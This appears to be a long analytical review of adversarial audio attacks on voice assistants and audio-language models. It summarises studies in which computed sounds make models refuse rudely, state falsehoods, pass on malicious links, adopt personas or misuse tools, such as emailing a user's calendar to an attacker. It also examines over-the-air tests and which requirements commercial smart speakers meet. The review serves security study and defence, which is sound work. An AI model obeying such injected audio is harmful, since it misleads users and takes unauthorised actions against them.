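A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the input and the reply so far. It then picks a token and adds it to the reply. After the question about the stars, a token such as "There" or "The" would normally have a high probability. The attacker's sound is meant to raise the probability of a different first token, and then of each token after it.

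Making a reply begin with a particular run of tokens takes a lot of control. Suppose the run is eight tokens long. If the sound gives each token a 50 per cent chance, the whole run appears in only about 0.4 per cent of replies (0.5 to the power of 8). At 99 per cent each, it appears in about 92 per cent. The model makes this somewhat easier, because each token raises the probability of a fitting next one. For example, "help" is already likely after "I'm afraid I can't", so the sound doesn't have to raise its probability much.

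For the same reason, the attacker doesn't have to control the entire reply. Chen, Song and colleagues specified only how it should begin and relied on the model to continue in a way that matched. Models don't always do so. In tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni were more likely than other models to state a planted falsehood and then correct it. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending an email that the attacker wanted sent.

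Forcing a rude refusal was easier than extracting forbidden instructions. When Chen, Song and colleagues made each sound for a single known question, the weak adversary, who wanted the rude refusal, succeeded in nearly every attempt on all the models they attacked directly. The strong adversary, who wanted harmful advice, succeeded on at most 64 per cent of requests on LLaMA-Omni. The researchers suggest that a fixed phrase is a simpler target than a coherent set of harmful instructions, and that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests but rarely covers abuse in reply to a harmless one. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

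### Why a transcript makes a difference

In a cascaded system, the language model receives only a transcript, so any part of the attacker's sound that the speech recogniser doesn't turn into words has no influence on it. But if the sound contains a clearly spoken instruction, the recogniser will probably write it down directly after the woman's question. Unless the software labels different speakers, the language model again gets both as one input with one label.

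Chen, Song and colleagues compared the two designs using a different kind of attack. They used a speech synthesiser to read written jailbreaks aloud to one cascaded model and three end-to-end ones. Jailbreaks in ordinary language worked on the cascaded model, since the recogniser turned them back into the original text. The gibberish strings of the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack failed on it. Punctuation, which a synthesiser can't pronounce, made up about 7 per cent of those strings, and transcripts of the spoken versions had a word error rate of 49 per cent.

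On the end-to-end models, the spoken jailbreaks succeeded 9.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 42.7 per cent for written versions on text models. One reason was that many end-to-end models accept only about 30 seconds of sound, while the ordinary-language jailbreaks lasted between 41 and 136 seconds on average, depending on the type. So the cascaded model was easier to attack with words. The researchers didn't play their suffix audio to a cascaded model, so the comparison doesn't show how well one would resist it.

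*AudioHijack*, an attack developed by Chen, Wang and colleagues, provides better evidence that a narrow channel hinders computed sound. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on average against twelve of the thirteen models they tested. Against the other, SpeechGPT, it produced the intended behaviour in 15 to 42 per cent of trials, depending on the behaviour. SpeechGPT converts all sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 entries. Two other models also use a fixed vocabulary, but with more than 16,300 entries, and they were as vulnerable as the rest. The researchers attribute SpeechGPT's resistance to its small vocabulary, which limits how finely an attacker can adjust what the model receives. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one model that may differ from the others in further ways.

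Giving the model a transcript instead of audio limits an attacker further, but the attacker can also target the speech recogniser that produces the transcript. Chen, Song and colleagues accept that older attacks on speech recognisers might be adapted to make a cascaded assistant transcribe a request that nobody spoke.

### Earlier attacks on speech recognisers

Those older attacks already worked without the attacker knowing in advance what the victim would say or when. In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) computed sounds shorter than a second that changed how a system classified live speech, without needing to be synchronised with it. They report average success rates above 89.6 per cent indoors and of 76.0 per cent in vehicles, where there was loud engine and road noise. One of their targets was a command recogniser, a program that picks from a short list of commands.

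In *SpecPatch* (2022), Guo, Wang and colleagues criticised earlier attacks for assuming that the user wouldn't notice the sound. A user who hears the assistant accept a strange command will probably speak up and cancel it. They designed their attack to deliver its command even if the user interrupts. The project page reports 100 per cent success despite interruptions, whether the audio was supplied as a file or played over the air, and commands almost four times as long as those in earlier attacks.

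*Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) altered the recognition of a user's speech in real time. Chen, Song and colleagues note that such attacks exploit weaknesses in microphones or need extra hardware to emit the signal, so an attacker can't carry them out by uploading a file. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes a single sound that comes before the speech and works across many recordings, including when the recogniser incorporates a language model.

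A generative model composes a new reply after processing the whole input, so a sound played after the user finishes speaking can change the entire reply. A speech recogniser transcribes its input roughly in order, so the same sound would most likely add text to the end of the transcript and leave the question intact. To change how the user's words are transcribed, an attacker generally has to interfere while the user is speaking.

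Attacking a generative model is also harder than attacking a recogniser, where the target is a label or a complete transcript. The attacker targets a fixed opening for the reply and needs the model to continue it suitably. Chen, Wang and colleagues add that the part of the input the attacker doesn't know strongly affects the reply.

### Making one sound work for any question

An attacker might compute a sound that makes the model respond to "How many stars are there in the Solar System?" with a rude refusal. Because the sound was fitted to that question, it may depend on the question's details. If the user asks for a pancake recipe instead, the same sound may no longer change the opening of the reply.

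Chen, Song and colleagues found that, on the open model Qwen-Audio, the success rate of sounds fitted to a single question fell to nearly 0 per cent when they were played after other questions. Sounds fitted to several questions at once succeeded at least 73 per cent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 76 per cent for the weak adversary). The researchers tested only with questions they had not used to prepare the sounds.

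The contrast is large enough to show that a sound has to be fitted to several questions, but the success rate may be lower than 73 per cent on other models. The researchers tested the weak adversary's universal sounds only on Qwen-Audio. They tested the strong adversary's on all eight open models, and Qwen-Audio was one of the two easiest targets, with 90 per cent of attempts succeeding. On six of the others, the rate was between 30 and 51 per cent. The strong adversary has a harder goal, so these rates don't predict the weak adversary's, but they do show that how well universal sounds work varies a great deal between models.

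*AudioHijack* partly fills this gap. Chen, Wang and colleagues presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026 and tested it on 13 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their attacker tampers with a recording that the user gives to the model, without knowing what the user will ask about it. The researchers call the user's request, which can be written or spoken, the context.

The researchers prepared sounds to make the model misbehave in six ways: claim that it couldn't hear the audio, refuse to help, state a falsehood, pass on a malicious link, adopt a different persona or misuse a software tool. They tested each sound in 100 contexts that they hadn't used to prepare it. For the five kinds of misbehaviour that don't involve tools, this came to 13,000 trials. They used three other language models to check whether each reply showed the intended behaviour.

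Average success ranged from 79 to 96 per cent. Both extremes came from the tool-misuse tests, which covered only the three models that can use tools. The highest was for a web search, and the lowest was for a two-step task in which the model had to look up the user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker. For the other five kinds of misbehaviour, averages across all 13 models ranged from 84 to 94 per cent. Sounds prepared on open models also worked on some commercial voice agents, though less reliably.

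### Competition for attention

Chen, Wang and colleagues explain these results by competition for the model's attention. In a language model, attention is a set of weights that determine how much each earlier part of the sequence contributes to the next token. The weights add up to one, so for an assistant that has received a question and an attacker's sound:

weight on developer's instructions + weight on question + weight on added sound + weight on reply so far = 1

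Giving more weight to the added sound leaves less for the rest of the input. The researchers found that successful attacks drew more attention to the added sound, while in failed attacks the attention stayed on the user's request. The weight on the sound also rose steadily while they were computing it, even when they were not trying to raise that weight.

On Voxtral-Mini, sounds fitted to a single context produced the intended behaviour in 18 to 65 per cent of trials with new contexts, while sounds fitted to many contexts did so in more than 77 per cent. Increasing the model's attention weights on the sound raised success by 11 to 33 percentage points for sounds fitted to a single context and by 1 to 14 points for sounds fitted to many.

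This is better evidence than the inspection alone, because success rose when the researchers intervened. But the gain was small for sounds that already worked in many contexts, so most of the improvement came from the variety of contexts. Attention weights also only partly explain how a model reaches its answer, because they show which parts of the input it drew on but not what it took from them.

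The researchers also placed a 15-second adversarial segment inside longer recordings. Success on one model fell from 97 per cent for a one-minute recording to 58 per cent for a ten-minute one, which fits the explanation because a longer recording has more material to dilute the segment. A question asked in a kitchen is much shorter, so it dilutes the attacker's sound much less. The questions in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* lasted 6.7 seconds on average, and the added sounds up to 5 seconds. A long earlier conversation might also dilute the sound, although neither group reports testing this.

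Although Chen, Wang and colleagues class *AUDIOJAILBREAK* with attacks that control the user's speech, its weak adversary closely resembles their own attacker:

| | *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, weak adversary | *AudioHijack* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's part of the input | A sound added after the user's speech | A recording that the user gives to the model |
| Unknown to the attacker | The question and its length | The user's written or spoken request |
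| Success with new questions or requests | At least 73%, on one model | 79–96% on average; 13 models, of which three for tool misuse |
| Tested through the air | Yes | No |

Because the two attackers are so similar, *AudioHijack* supports the claim that one sound can work across many requests and models. The researchers supplied their audio as files, so the paper doesn't show that such a sound would still work when played aloud in a kitchen.

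### What the room does to the sound

The room adds echoes to the attacker's sound, as it does to the assistant's own voice, and its surfaces absorb some frequencies more than others. If the attacker's loudspeaker is one metre from the assistant and one reflection travels five metres, the reflection arrives nearly 12 ms after the direct sound, because sound travels about 343 metres a second. For an assistant that measures the sound 16,000 times a second, that delay is about 187 measurements, and the microphone records the sum of the two copies. A real room adds many more reflections, and their delays change if someone moves the loudspeaker.

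People and speech recognisers cope with moderate echo because words remain recognisable when the waveform changes. Adversarial audio is more fragile because its effect can depend on details of the waveform that carry no meaning for a listener. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* reports that VoiceJailbreak, an earlier attack that tells the model a persuasive story in ordinary speech, worked about as well through the air as from a file. VoiceJailbreak contains no computed alteration that playback in a room could damage.

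Chen, Song and colleagues tested their own sounds on Qwen-Audio in a 10-by-4-metre room, with an air conditioner running and traffic outside. When they prepared the sounds without allowing for echoes, none of the weak adversary's ten tries worked for any prompt, even though they had put no limit on how strongly they could alter the recording. In earlier attacks on systems that recognise speakers, stronger alterations had often been enough to overcome echoes.

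Sounds prepared with echoes in mind worked much better, but the result depended on where the loudspeakers stood. One loudspeaker played the user's question and another played the attacker's sound, each a metre from the microphone. The attack worked at least once in ten tries for every prompt when the loudspeakers were on opposite sides of the microphone, and for 70 per cent of prompts when they were on the same side, at an angle of 60 degrees.

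An attacker in a kitchen needs a single sound that works despite the echoes and without knowing the question in advance. Chen, Song and colleagues don't say whether they fitted each sound they played in the room to one question or to several. If they fitted each sound to the question it followed, the 100 and 70 per cent figures overstate how well an attack would work when the woman can ask anything.

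## What did the experiments measure?

The main experiments measured how often a model began its reply with words the attacker chose. The model received a recorded question with the attacker's sound at the end. When the researchers supplied this recording as a file, open models began with the chosen words almost every time. The attack worked in 22 to 44 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, when they played the sound across a room at the longest distance they tried.

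### Fifty questions, ten attempts each

To represent ordinary users, Chen, Song and colleagues picked 50 everyday questions at random from a public collection. They joined their sound to the end of each recorded question and gave the result to eight open audio-language models. Some of these models choose their words partly at random, so the same recording can lead to different replies. The researchers therefore tried each question ten times and calculated the attack success rate (ASR) in two ways:

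ASR1 = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

ASR2 = questions with at least one successful attempt ÷ all questions

An attempt succeeded if the reply began with a particular rude refusal. If the refusal came later, a researcher read the reply and decided whether the words before it were only noise added by the model. This rule needs little judgement, but it covers only the opening. An attempt would still count as a success if the model began with the refusal and then answered the user's question.

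The researchers used a stricter rule for the strong adversary, who wants forbidden instructions. A separate language model, trained to judge such replies, counted a reply as a success only if it contained the harmful material, and not if it only promised to provide it. The two adversaries' success rates therefore measure different things, and the weak adversary's rates are higher partly because its test was easier.

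When the researchers fitted each sound to the question it would follow, the weak adversary's ASR1 and ASR2 were both close to 100 per cent. The lowest figures, in the high eighties, were for the model LLaSM. Most versions of the sound worked every time even when they lasted only half a second, and starting the sound up to a tenth of a second after the user stopped speaking made almost no difference.

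These figures show how completely a late sound can control the models under ideal conditions. The universal test on Qwen-Audio better indicates how well the attack works when the attacker doesn't know the question. Its success rate was at least 73 per cent.

The researchers also tried eight other openings on Qwen-Audio, including insults, false medical claims and encouragement of violence. ASR1 ranged from 89 to 100 per cent. Only "leakage of sensitive information" reached 100 per cent. Its target was an opening that announces the phone number the user has just given, but everyday questions rarely include one, so the model probably had nothing to leak. The result shows that the attacker can make the model start such a sentence, which is much less serious than making it reveal private data.

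It is also unclear how much of the success came from the computed part of the sound. Some recordings worked unaltered, but Chen, Song and colleagues don't say how often. Their success rates exclude prompts that didn't need the attack, which is reasonable for measuring what the alteration adds. A defender would also want to know how often an ordinary spoken instruction is enough, because anyone can record one.

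Leaving prompts out can also make a percentage look more reliable than it is. In tests of the strong adversary's sounds on models they weren't made for, every ASR2 figure for the model SALMONN is a multiple of one third. This suggests that only three of the 50 requests remained after the exclusions, so a score of 100 per cent would mean three out of three. The weak adversary's figures are probably based on many more questions, since a model seldom answers a harmless question with abuse unless something prompts it.

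### What ASR2 can hide

Under ASR2, an attack counts as successful if at least one of ten attempts with the same question succeeds, but a user normally asks a question once. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that all ten would fail would be 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent, so the expected ASR2 would be about 89 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance per attempt, it would still be about 65 per cent.

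This calculation can't be reversed to recover ASR1 from a published ASR2, because real attempts may not be independent. If a sound worked every time after some questions and never after others, the two rates would be equal. If each successful question worked only once in ten attempts, ASR1 would be a tenth of ASR2. Without more information, ASR1 could be anywhere between these limits.

ASR1 is the more useful figure for the woman in the kitchen because it estimates the chance that the attack works on the question she has just asked. It can also be used to estimate how many answers would be hijacked if the device stayed in her kitchen for a week. If ASR1 is 22 per cent and she asks 50 questions in that time, she can expect about 11 hijacked answers, provided that the sound reaches the assistant in time and works as well on her questions as on those in the test.

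### Results on GPT-4o-Audio

The figures of 13 to 34 per cent for GPT-4o-Audio are ASR2, the share of questions for which at least one of ten attempts worked. The researchers prepared sounds on each of the eight open models and uploaded the audio to OpenAI's model. Sounds from the least useful open model gave an ASR2 of 13 per cent, so the success rate for a single attempt must lie between 1.3 and 13 per cent. Sounds from the most useful one gave 34 per cent, so the single-attempt rate must lie between 3.4 and 34 per cent.

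Even the low end of these ranges shows a real weakness, because the attacker had no access to the model's internals. The strong adversary failed every time against the same model, and Chen, Song and colleagues think this is because OpenAI's safety training and filters caught the harmful requests. An everyday question followed by a rude refusal contains no harmful request, so the same protections may have had little to detect.

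The researchers don't say whether they tailored these sounds to individual questions. If they did, an attacker who doesn't know the question would succeed less often. They supplied the audio as files, except in a room test that used only open models. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a sound played in a room can control a commercial model it wasn't made for.

Success on one model does not reliably predict success on another. When the strong adversary used sounds made on Qwen-Audio against Mini-Omni, they worked at least once for 57.5 per cent of requests and in 17.3 per cent of attempts. They never worked on Qwen2-Audio, the next model in the same family as Qwen-Audio. The researchers suspect this is because its developers trained it on private data.

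GPT-4o-Audio, which OpenAI released in 2024, is also an old target. OpenAI released a newer speech model, gpt-audio, in August 2025, and Chen, Song and colleagues report no tests on it. Results for GPT-4o-Audio may not apply to gpt-audio, but there is little reason to assume that newer models resist attacks better.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models against a different attack, in which a spoken command overlaps the user's speech. Averaged over ten versions of the attack, GPT-4o-Audio followed the attacker's command in 49.6 per cent of tests and Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro in 69.1 per cent. The attack succeeded least often against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 27 per cent, but that model also carried out only 42 per cent of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily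 mean good security, because a model that often fails to carry out its user's requests will often fail to carry out an attacker's too.

Chen, Wang and colleagues used *AudioHijack* to make three commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure run searches, download malicious files and email user information without permission. Some companies publish models closely related to their commercial ones, and attackers can practise on these.

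### The room test

In the room test, Chen, Song and colleagues played the question from one loudspeaker and the attacker's sound from another, recorded both with a phone, and gave the recording to the model. They tested all eight open models at three distances, with the loudspeakers on opposite sides of the phone. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Model | ASR1 at 1 m | ASR2 at 1 m | ASR1 at 2 m | ASR2 at 2 m | ASR1 at 3 m | ASR2 at 3 m |
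|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 70 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 22 | 30 |
| Mini-Omni | 80 | 100 | 64 | 88 | 40 | 66 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 82 | 100 | 66 | 90 | 42 | 68 |
| SALMONN | 84 | 100 | 68 | 92 | 44 | 70 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 82 | 100 | 66 | 90 | 42 | 68 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 78 | 98 | 62 | 86 | 38 | 62 |
| BLSP | 80 | 100 | 64 | 88 | 40 | 66 |
| LLaSM | 66 | 94 | 48 | 72 | 28 | 46 |

At one metre, the attack looks almost certain to work when measured by ASR2, but when measured by ASR1, 16 to 34 per cent of attempts failed. At three metres, most attempts failed on every model. The average ASR1 across the eight models fell from 78 per cent at one metre to 60 per cent at two and 37 per cent at three. Chen, Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the sound growing fainter and the room distorting it more.

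The ten attempts at each question were also not independent. On Qwen-Audio at three metres, 22 per cent of attempts succeeded. If they had been independent, about 92 per cent of questions should have had at least one success, but only 30 per cent did. On those questions, about 73 per cent of attempts succeeded. Success therefore depended heavily on something that stayed the same across the ten attempts, such as the question itself.

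The recording could also explain the result. The researchers don't say whether they played each sound ten times or recorded it once and gave the model that recording ten times. Ten playbacks would test the attack against small changes in the room, such as noise from a passing car. If they used one recording, the ten runs would test only the randomness in the model's choice of words, and a bad recording could make all ten fail.

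The numbers in the table are also unusually regular. Between one and two metres, six of the eight models lost exactly 16 points of ASR1, and between two and three metres the same six lost exactly 24 more. Every ASR1 figure is an even whole number, although ten attempts at each of 50 questions would allow steps of 0.2 points. Different models in a noisy room would normally give less tidy results. The way the researchers summarised their data may be a harmless explanation, but they don't give one. Until someone examines the raw results or repeats the test, the general fall with distance is more reliable than the exact percentages.

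All the figures in the table also come from the layout that favoured the attack. With both loudspeakers on the same side of the phone, ASR2 on Qwen-Audio at one metre fell from 100 to 70 per cent. A real attacker can choose where to hide a loudspeaker but not where the user stands, so some questions will come from a less favourable angle.

Liu and colleagues also moved their sound source in steps from directly in front of the device to its side, keeping it half a metre away. Average success fell from 69 to 28 per cent, although some combinations of model and attack still worked about half the time from the side. Chen, Song and colleagues changed the angle between the two loudspeakers rather than the angle between the source and the device, so the results can't be combined into one rule about where an attack works.

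Chen, Song and colleagues don't say how loud either loudspeaker was in the room test, and a louder sound would probably carry further. They also don't make clear whether the loudspeaker playing the questions moved away along with the attacker's. If it did, the questions grew fainter too, and the figures don't isolate the effect of the attacker's distance.

The test also left out the assistant's decision about when the user had finished speaking. The phone kept recording until the question and the attack sound were both over, so the model always received the complete attack sound in the same input as the question. The recording came from a phone's microphone instead of a smart speaker's, and no smart speaker processed it before the model received it. The success rates therefore apply only when the attack sound arrives in time and the speaker's software doesn't damage it.

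### The listener study

Chen, Song and colleagues also recruited 30 English speakers through an online survey service. The participants listened to clips and decided whether each contained no instruction, a harmless instruction, a harmful instruction or an unclear one. The researchers added three silent clips and excluded anyone who claimed to hear an instruction in them. The remaining participants took 17 minutes on average.

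Participants judged the undisguised attack clips harmful 83 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for plain recordings of harmful requests. The researchers also disguised some clips in four ways. With two of the disguises, participants judged that the clip contained no instruction 90 per cent of the time. With a third, they judged the instruction harmless 73 per cent of the time, and with the fourth, they judged it unclear 65 per cent of the time. Each kind of clip had three examples, so each percentage is based on at most 90 judgements.

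The disguises clearly made it harder to recognise what the clips were for. But the participants didn't hear the clips at home just after asking an assistant a question, and nobody asked them whether they would find such a sound suspicious in that situation. Someone may hear no instruction in a noise and still wonder where it came from, especially if the assistant then insults them.

The clips also seem to have come from the strong adversary's attack, since they were compared with recordings of harmful requests. The weak adversary's sounds may be easier or harder to recognise. The room test used only undisguised sounds, so the study doesn't show that a sound can both fool a listener and work when played through the air.

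Liu and colleagues tested people in a more realistic setting. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory asked a commercial AI phone to check the weather and plan a route, while the researchers played some form of hidden command over their speech. The volunteers didn't know when an attack would come or what it would sound like. Each completed 30 trials, indoors and outdoors, and the researchers recorded separately whether they noticed anything odd and whether they understood it.

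The kind of sound that volunteers were least likely to notice made the phone carry out the attacker's command in about 60 per cent of trials. Some other kinds worked well, but people often noticed them. With a third kind, volunteers might hear a voice without understanding it. The online survey didn't distinguish between noticing a voice and understanding it, which matters because a user who only notices the voice can still stop the assistant. All the volunteers were aged 20 to 40 and had good hearing. The attacks overlapped their speech, so the results don't show how people would react to a sound that begins after they finish speaking.

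### Replications and other tests through the air

No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the suffix experiment. The similarly named *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers hostile requests in general and doesn't test a sound played after someone else's question. It introduced a collection of 1,495 hostile recordings for testing how well models resist forbidden requests, and none of the models tested resisted consistently.

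Sadasivan and colleagues ran the closest earlier test on an audio-language model. They played computed noise through a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded it with a phone and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio. They then generated ten replies, each with a different random seed (a number that determines the model's random choices). The intended words appeared in none, seven or all ten of the replies, depending on how they had prepared the noise.

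This supports the claim that computed sound can still work when played in a real room if the attacker prepares it for that. But Sadasivan and colleagues played the noise alone, with no user's question to compete with it, and they don't give the distance between the laptop and the phone. The ten seeds tested variation in the model's replies, not in the playback.

In a second experiment, the researchers played a different computed noise over 25 speech recordings that Qwen2-Audio had to transcribe. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the words it produces and has a minimum of 1. It averaged about 1 for clean speech, 3 with ordinary random noise and 14 with the computed noise, though the last figure varied widely between recordings. The experiment shows that a sound can make a model worse at understanding someone's speech, which is easier than making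 it give a particular reply.

The three main tests of audio-language models through the air differ in almost every respect:

| | Chen and colleagues | Sadasivan and colleagues, first experiment | Liu and colleagues, volunteer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the sound plays | After a question | Alone | During the user's speech |
| User | Recording from a loudspeaker | None | Live volunteer |
| Equipment under attack | Phone recording given to open models | Phone recording given to an open model | Commercial AI phone |
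| Distance | 1–3 m | Not given | Not given for these trials |
| Result | 22–44% of attempts at 3 m | 0%, 70% or 100%, depending on preparation | About 60% for the least noticeable kind |

Only the first of these experiments tests the suffix attack and only the last tests a finished product. Liu and colleagues say that smart speakers and other devices need testing before anyone generalises from their results.

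They also tried one version of their attack on three further models at distances of two to five metres. The attack failed on one model at three metres but worked on it at four and five. They report only whether the attack worked at each distance, so this probably reflects chance more than any advantage of greater distance, which is why a test needs repeated playbacks.

Distance doesn't affect every attack equally. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) used a different kind of signal, and its main success score fell only from 0.780 at one metre to 0.760 at four. Chen, Song and colleagues measured success differently, so the scores themselves aren't comparable, but success fell much faster with distance in the suffix test. That drop may therefore be specific to the kind of sound used in the suffix test rather than common to attacks through the air.

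Tests on speech recognisers show how researchers could improve the experiments. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) used almost the same layout, with one loudspeaker for the speech and another for the attacker's sound, each a metre from the microphone on opposite sides. In tests with a single loudspeaker, the researchers adjusted the volume so that every recording was equally loud at the microphone. The attack made at least 80 per cent of the words in the transcript wrong, but the researchers had first tampered with the recogniser to make it react to the sound, which a household attacker has no opportunity to do.

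*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) addressed the problem of repeated attempts by playing and recording each sound ten times. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) also played unaltered speech through the same loudspeaker and recorded it with the same phones, to measure how many errors the room and equipment caused on their own. A similar control for the suffix attack would play each question alone, then with the plain spoken instruction, and then with the computed sound. Comparing the three would show how often the model misunderstands a question from three metres away without any attack, and how much an attacker gains by computing a sound instead of speaking the instruction.

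## Would it work on the speakers people own, and what harm could it do?

Chen, Song and colleagues recorded their sounds with a phone, and Chen, Wang and colleagues supplied theirs as files, so neither group measured how well the attack works on a household smart speaker. Information published by Google and Amazon shows which of the attack's requirements their current assistants meet and which remain in doubt. If the attack did work, the most likely harm would be a bad answer. An unauthorised action, such as sending an email, could do more damage, but only if the assistant had the right tools and used them without checking with the user.

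### Does the language model receive the sound?

Gemini for Home is replacing Google Assistant on Google's speakers and displays. According to Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, early access covers 20 countries, and a household that switches can't switch back. The new assistant also runs on old hardware, including the first Google Home Mini, so a family can get a generative assistant through an update.

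According to Neowin's *Google Home Spring 2026 Update brings new automation starters, camera features*, that update moved the assistant to the Gemini 3.1 model. The assistant could be either cascaded or end-to-end. Gemini models can take live speech as input, as they do in Google's developer interface, but they also accept text, so Google could transcribe each request first. Which design Google uses is the most important unknown, because Chen, Song and colleagues didn't try their sound on a cascade.

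Amazon's Alexa+ is just as hard to classify. VentureBeat reports that it includes the encoder, which turns sound into numbers, and the speech synthesiser from Nova Sonic, an Amazon speech model for developers. Amazon presents Nova Sonic as a single model that replaces the usual cascade of recogniser, language model and synthesiser. But the recogniser in a cascade also needs an encoder, so Alexa+ could use Nova Sonic's and still be a cascade. Before Alexa+, Amazon announced plans for a generative Alexa and described a new speech recognition engine built with large models. That fits a cascade better, although Amazon may have changed the design since.

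Alexa+ also uses more than one language model. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says the assistant sends each request to whichever specialised model or service suits it, and that the models include Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. In a talk summarised in DEV Community's *Building and managing conversational AI at scale*, Amazon engineers said that routing requests accurately was one of their main difficulties.

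Routing also makes the attack harder. The researchers computed each sound to control the model that writes the reply. If a separate model chooses where to send the request, the sound may have no effect on that model, or may make it send the request somewhere the attacker didn't plan for. If the routing model passes on only text, the model that writes the reply never receives the sound.

### When is the microphone open?

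Both assistants normally wait for the user to say a wake word. Amazon has also described a way for customers who enrol in its face recognition feature to start a conversation without one, by looking at the screen of an Echo Show. This opens the session for the attacker just as saying the wake word would.

After the user asks a question, the attacker can act only in the short wait before the device detects that the user has stopped speaking. Google offers two features that keep the microphone open for longer, and each gives the attacker a different opportunity.

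The first is Continued Conversation, which households can turn on in the app. Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation* explains that the microphone stays active for a few seconds after each answer, while lights on the speaker pulse, so people can ask a follow-up question without repeating the wake phrase. It works for everyone in the house, including guests. An attacker could time a sound to fall within a few seconds much more easily than within half a second, but the assistant would receive it as a new request rather than as a suffix.

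Google says this version is better at telling commands from household chatter, and Android Authority reports that an update made it better at ignoring background speech. These filters are meant to stop conversations from setting off the assistant. They might also reject an attacker's sound, but a filter that detects people talking to each other could easily let through a noise that resembles neither chatter nor a command.

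The second feature, Gemini Live, is an open-ended conversation that the user starts by asking the assistant to chat. It requires a paid subscription and isn't available on some older Google speakers or any speakers from other makers. According to 9to5Google, once the conversation has begun, the user doesn't need the wake phrase and can interrupt the answers. An attacker would have many chances to add a sound during a ten-minute chat.

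Gemini Live gives an attacker the most opportunities, but it can do less than the ordinary assistant. Google says users can't chat while giving commands such as turning on the lights or creating a calendar event. That makes Gemini Live a poor way to trigger unauthorised actions, although an attack could produce a bad answer just as it could with the ordinary assistant.

The table sets the attack's main requirements against these products.

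| Requirement | Gemini for Home and Alexa+ |
|---|---|
| Someone opens a session | Met, because the user does this |
| The sound arrives before the endpoint | Possible, but the attacker has little time |
| The language model receives sound instead of a transcript | Unclear for both |
| A sound prepared on an open model also controls the product's model | Untested in either study |
| The sound still works after passing through the room and the speaker's own audio processing | Tested only with a phone as the microphone |

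An attempt succeeds only if all of these hold at once, so the overall rate could be low even if each one is fairly likely. Suppose the sound arrives in time after half of all questions, would control the product's model in 10 per cent of attempts if supplied as a file, and keeps its effect 40 per cent of the time when played in the room. If these chances are independent, the attack works on 2 per cent of questions:

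0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02

These figures are invented, and the true rate could be zero if the assistant is a cascade whose recogniser drops the sound. At 2 per cent, a family that asks 50 questions a week would get about one hijacked answer. They would also hear up to 49 strange noises that had no effect, and would probably look for the source. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs a much higher success rate than one who only needs the attack to work once.

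### Bad answers

Sounds made by the weak adversary got the open model Qwen-Audio to begin its reply with the adversary's chosen words in at least 89 per cent of attempts for every kind of harmful reply tested. The harm depends on what the reply says and who hears it.

A refusal is usually just a nuisance, because the user can look up the answer on a phone. It is more serious for someone who can't easily use a screen. Chen, Song and colleagues point out that some systems have no text interface, including speech devices for people with disabilities and automated telephone lines. Someone who depends on one of these could lose the service while the attack continues.

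False advice is most dangerous when it seems to answer the user's question. The attacker can't match the advice to the question, because they prepare the sound before the user speaks. If one question in 50 is about health, a sound that forces a false medical claim will produce a plausible answer to that question and an absurd one to the other 49. The family may stop trusting the assistant before anyone asks the health question. The risk is higher on a device that people use for a single purpose. Chen, Song and colleagues mention voice-assisted diagnostic systems, where nearly every question is about health and the false claim would seldom seem out of place.

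A reply that encourages self-harm can do damage even if it doesn't fit the question. Most people would assume the speaker had malfunctioned, but a child or someone in crisis might not. By default, Google filters sensitive topics from the assistant's replies to guests. It always filters them for children whose voices it recognises, and a household can extend the filter to everyone. The filter may block some abusive replies, depending on how it works, but it can do little about a rude refusal, which doesn't have to mention a sensitive topic.

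A single hijacked reply could also affect later ones. According to Android Authority's *Google Home’s latest update tackles one of voice control’s biggest annoyances* (2026), Gemini for Home can now keep track of a conversation for up to 15 minutes, so it could draw on a false statement it has just made. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which a sound planted an instruction in the model's own reply, and the instruction then influenced the rest of the dialogue. One of the behaviours in *AudioHijack* has a similar aim, as the model says it will keep up a new persona from now on. Neither experiment used Gemini for Home, so it is not known whether a planted instruction would last 15 minutes there.

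### Unauthorised actions

A hijacked request can only use the tools the assistant has, so it can do more as assistants gain tools. Gemini for Home can control lights and other devices, play media, set alarms, and edit calendars, lists and reminders, all without a subscription. At the launch of Alexa+, Amazon (2025) previewed a feature that would let customers add ingredients to a grocery order by talking.

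The best evidence that computed sound can trigger tools on a commercial model comes from the *AudioHijack* tests on three voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. Chen, Wang and colleagues prepared the sounds using open models on their own computers. For each kind of misbehaviour, they picked 50 trials that had succeeded on the open models and sent the same audio to the commercial agents through the companies' programming interfaces. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each agent misbehaved as the researchers intended.

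| Intended misbehaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral-Mini | Mistral, Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it can't hear the audio | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuse to help | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| State a falsehood | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Pass on a malicious link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
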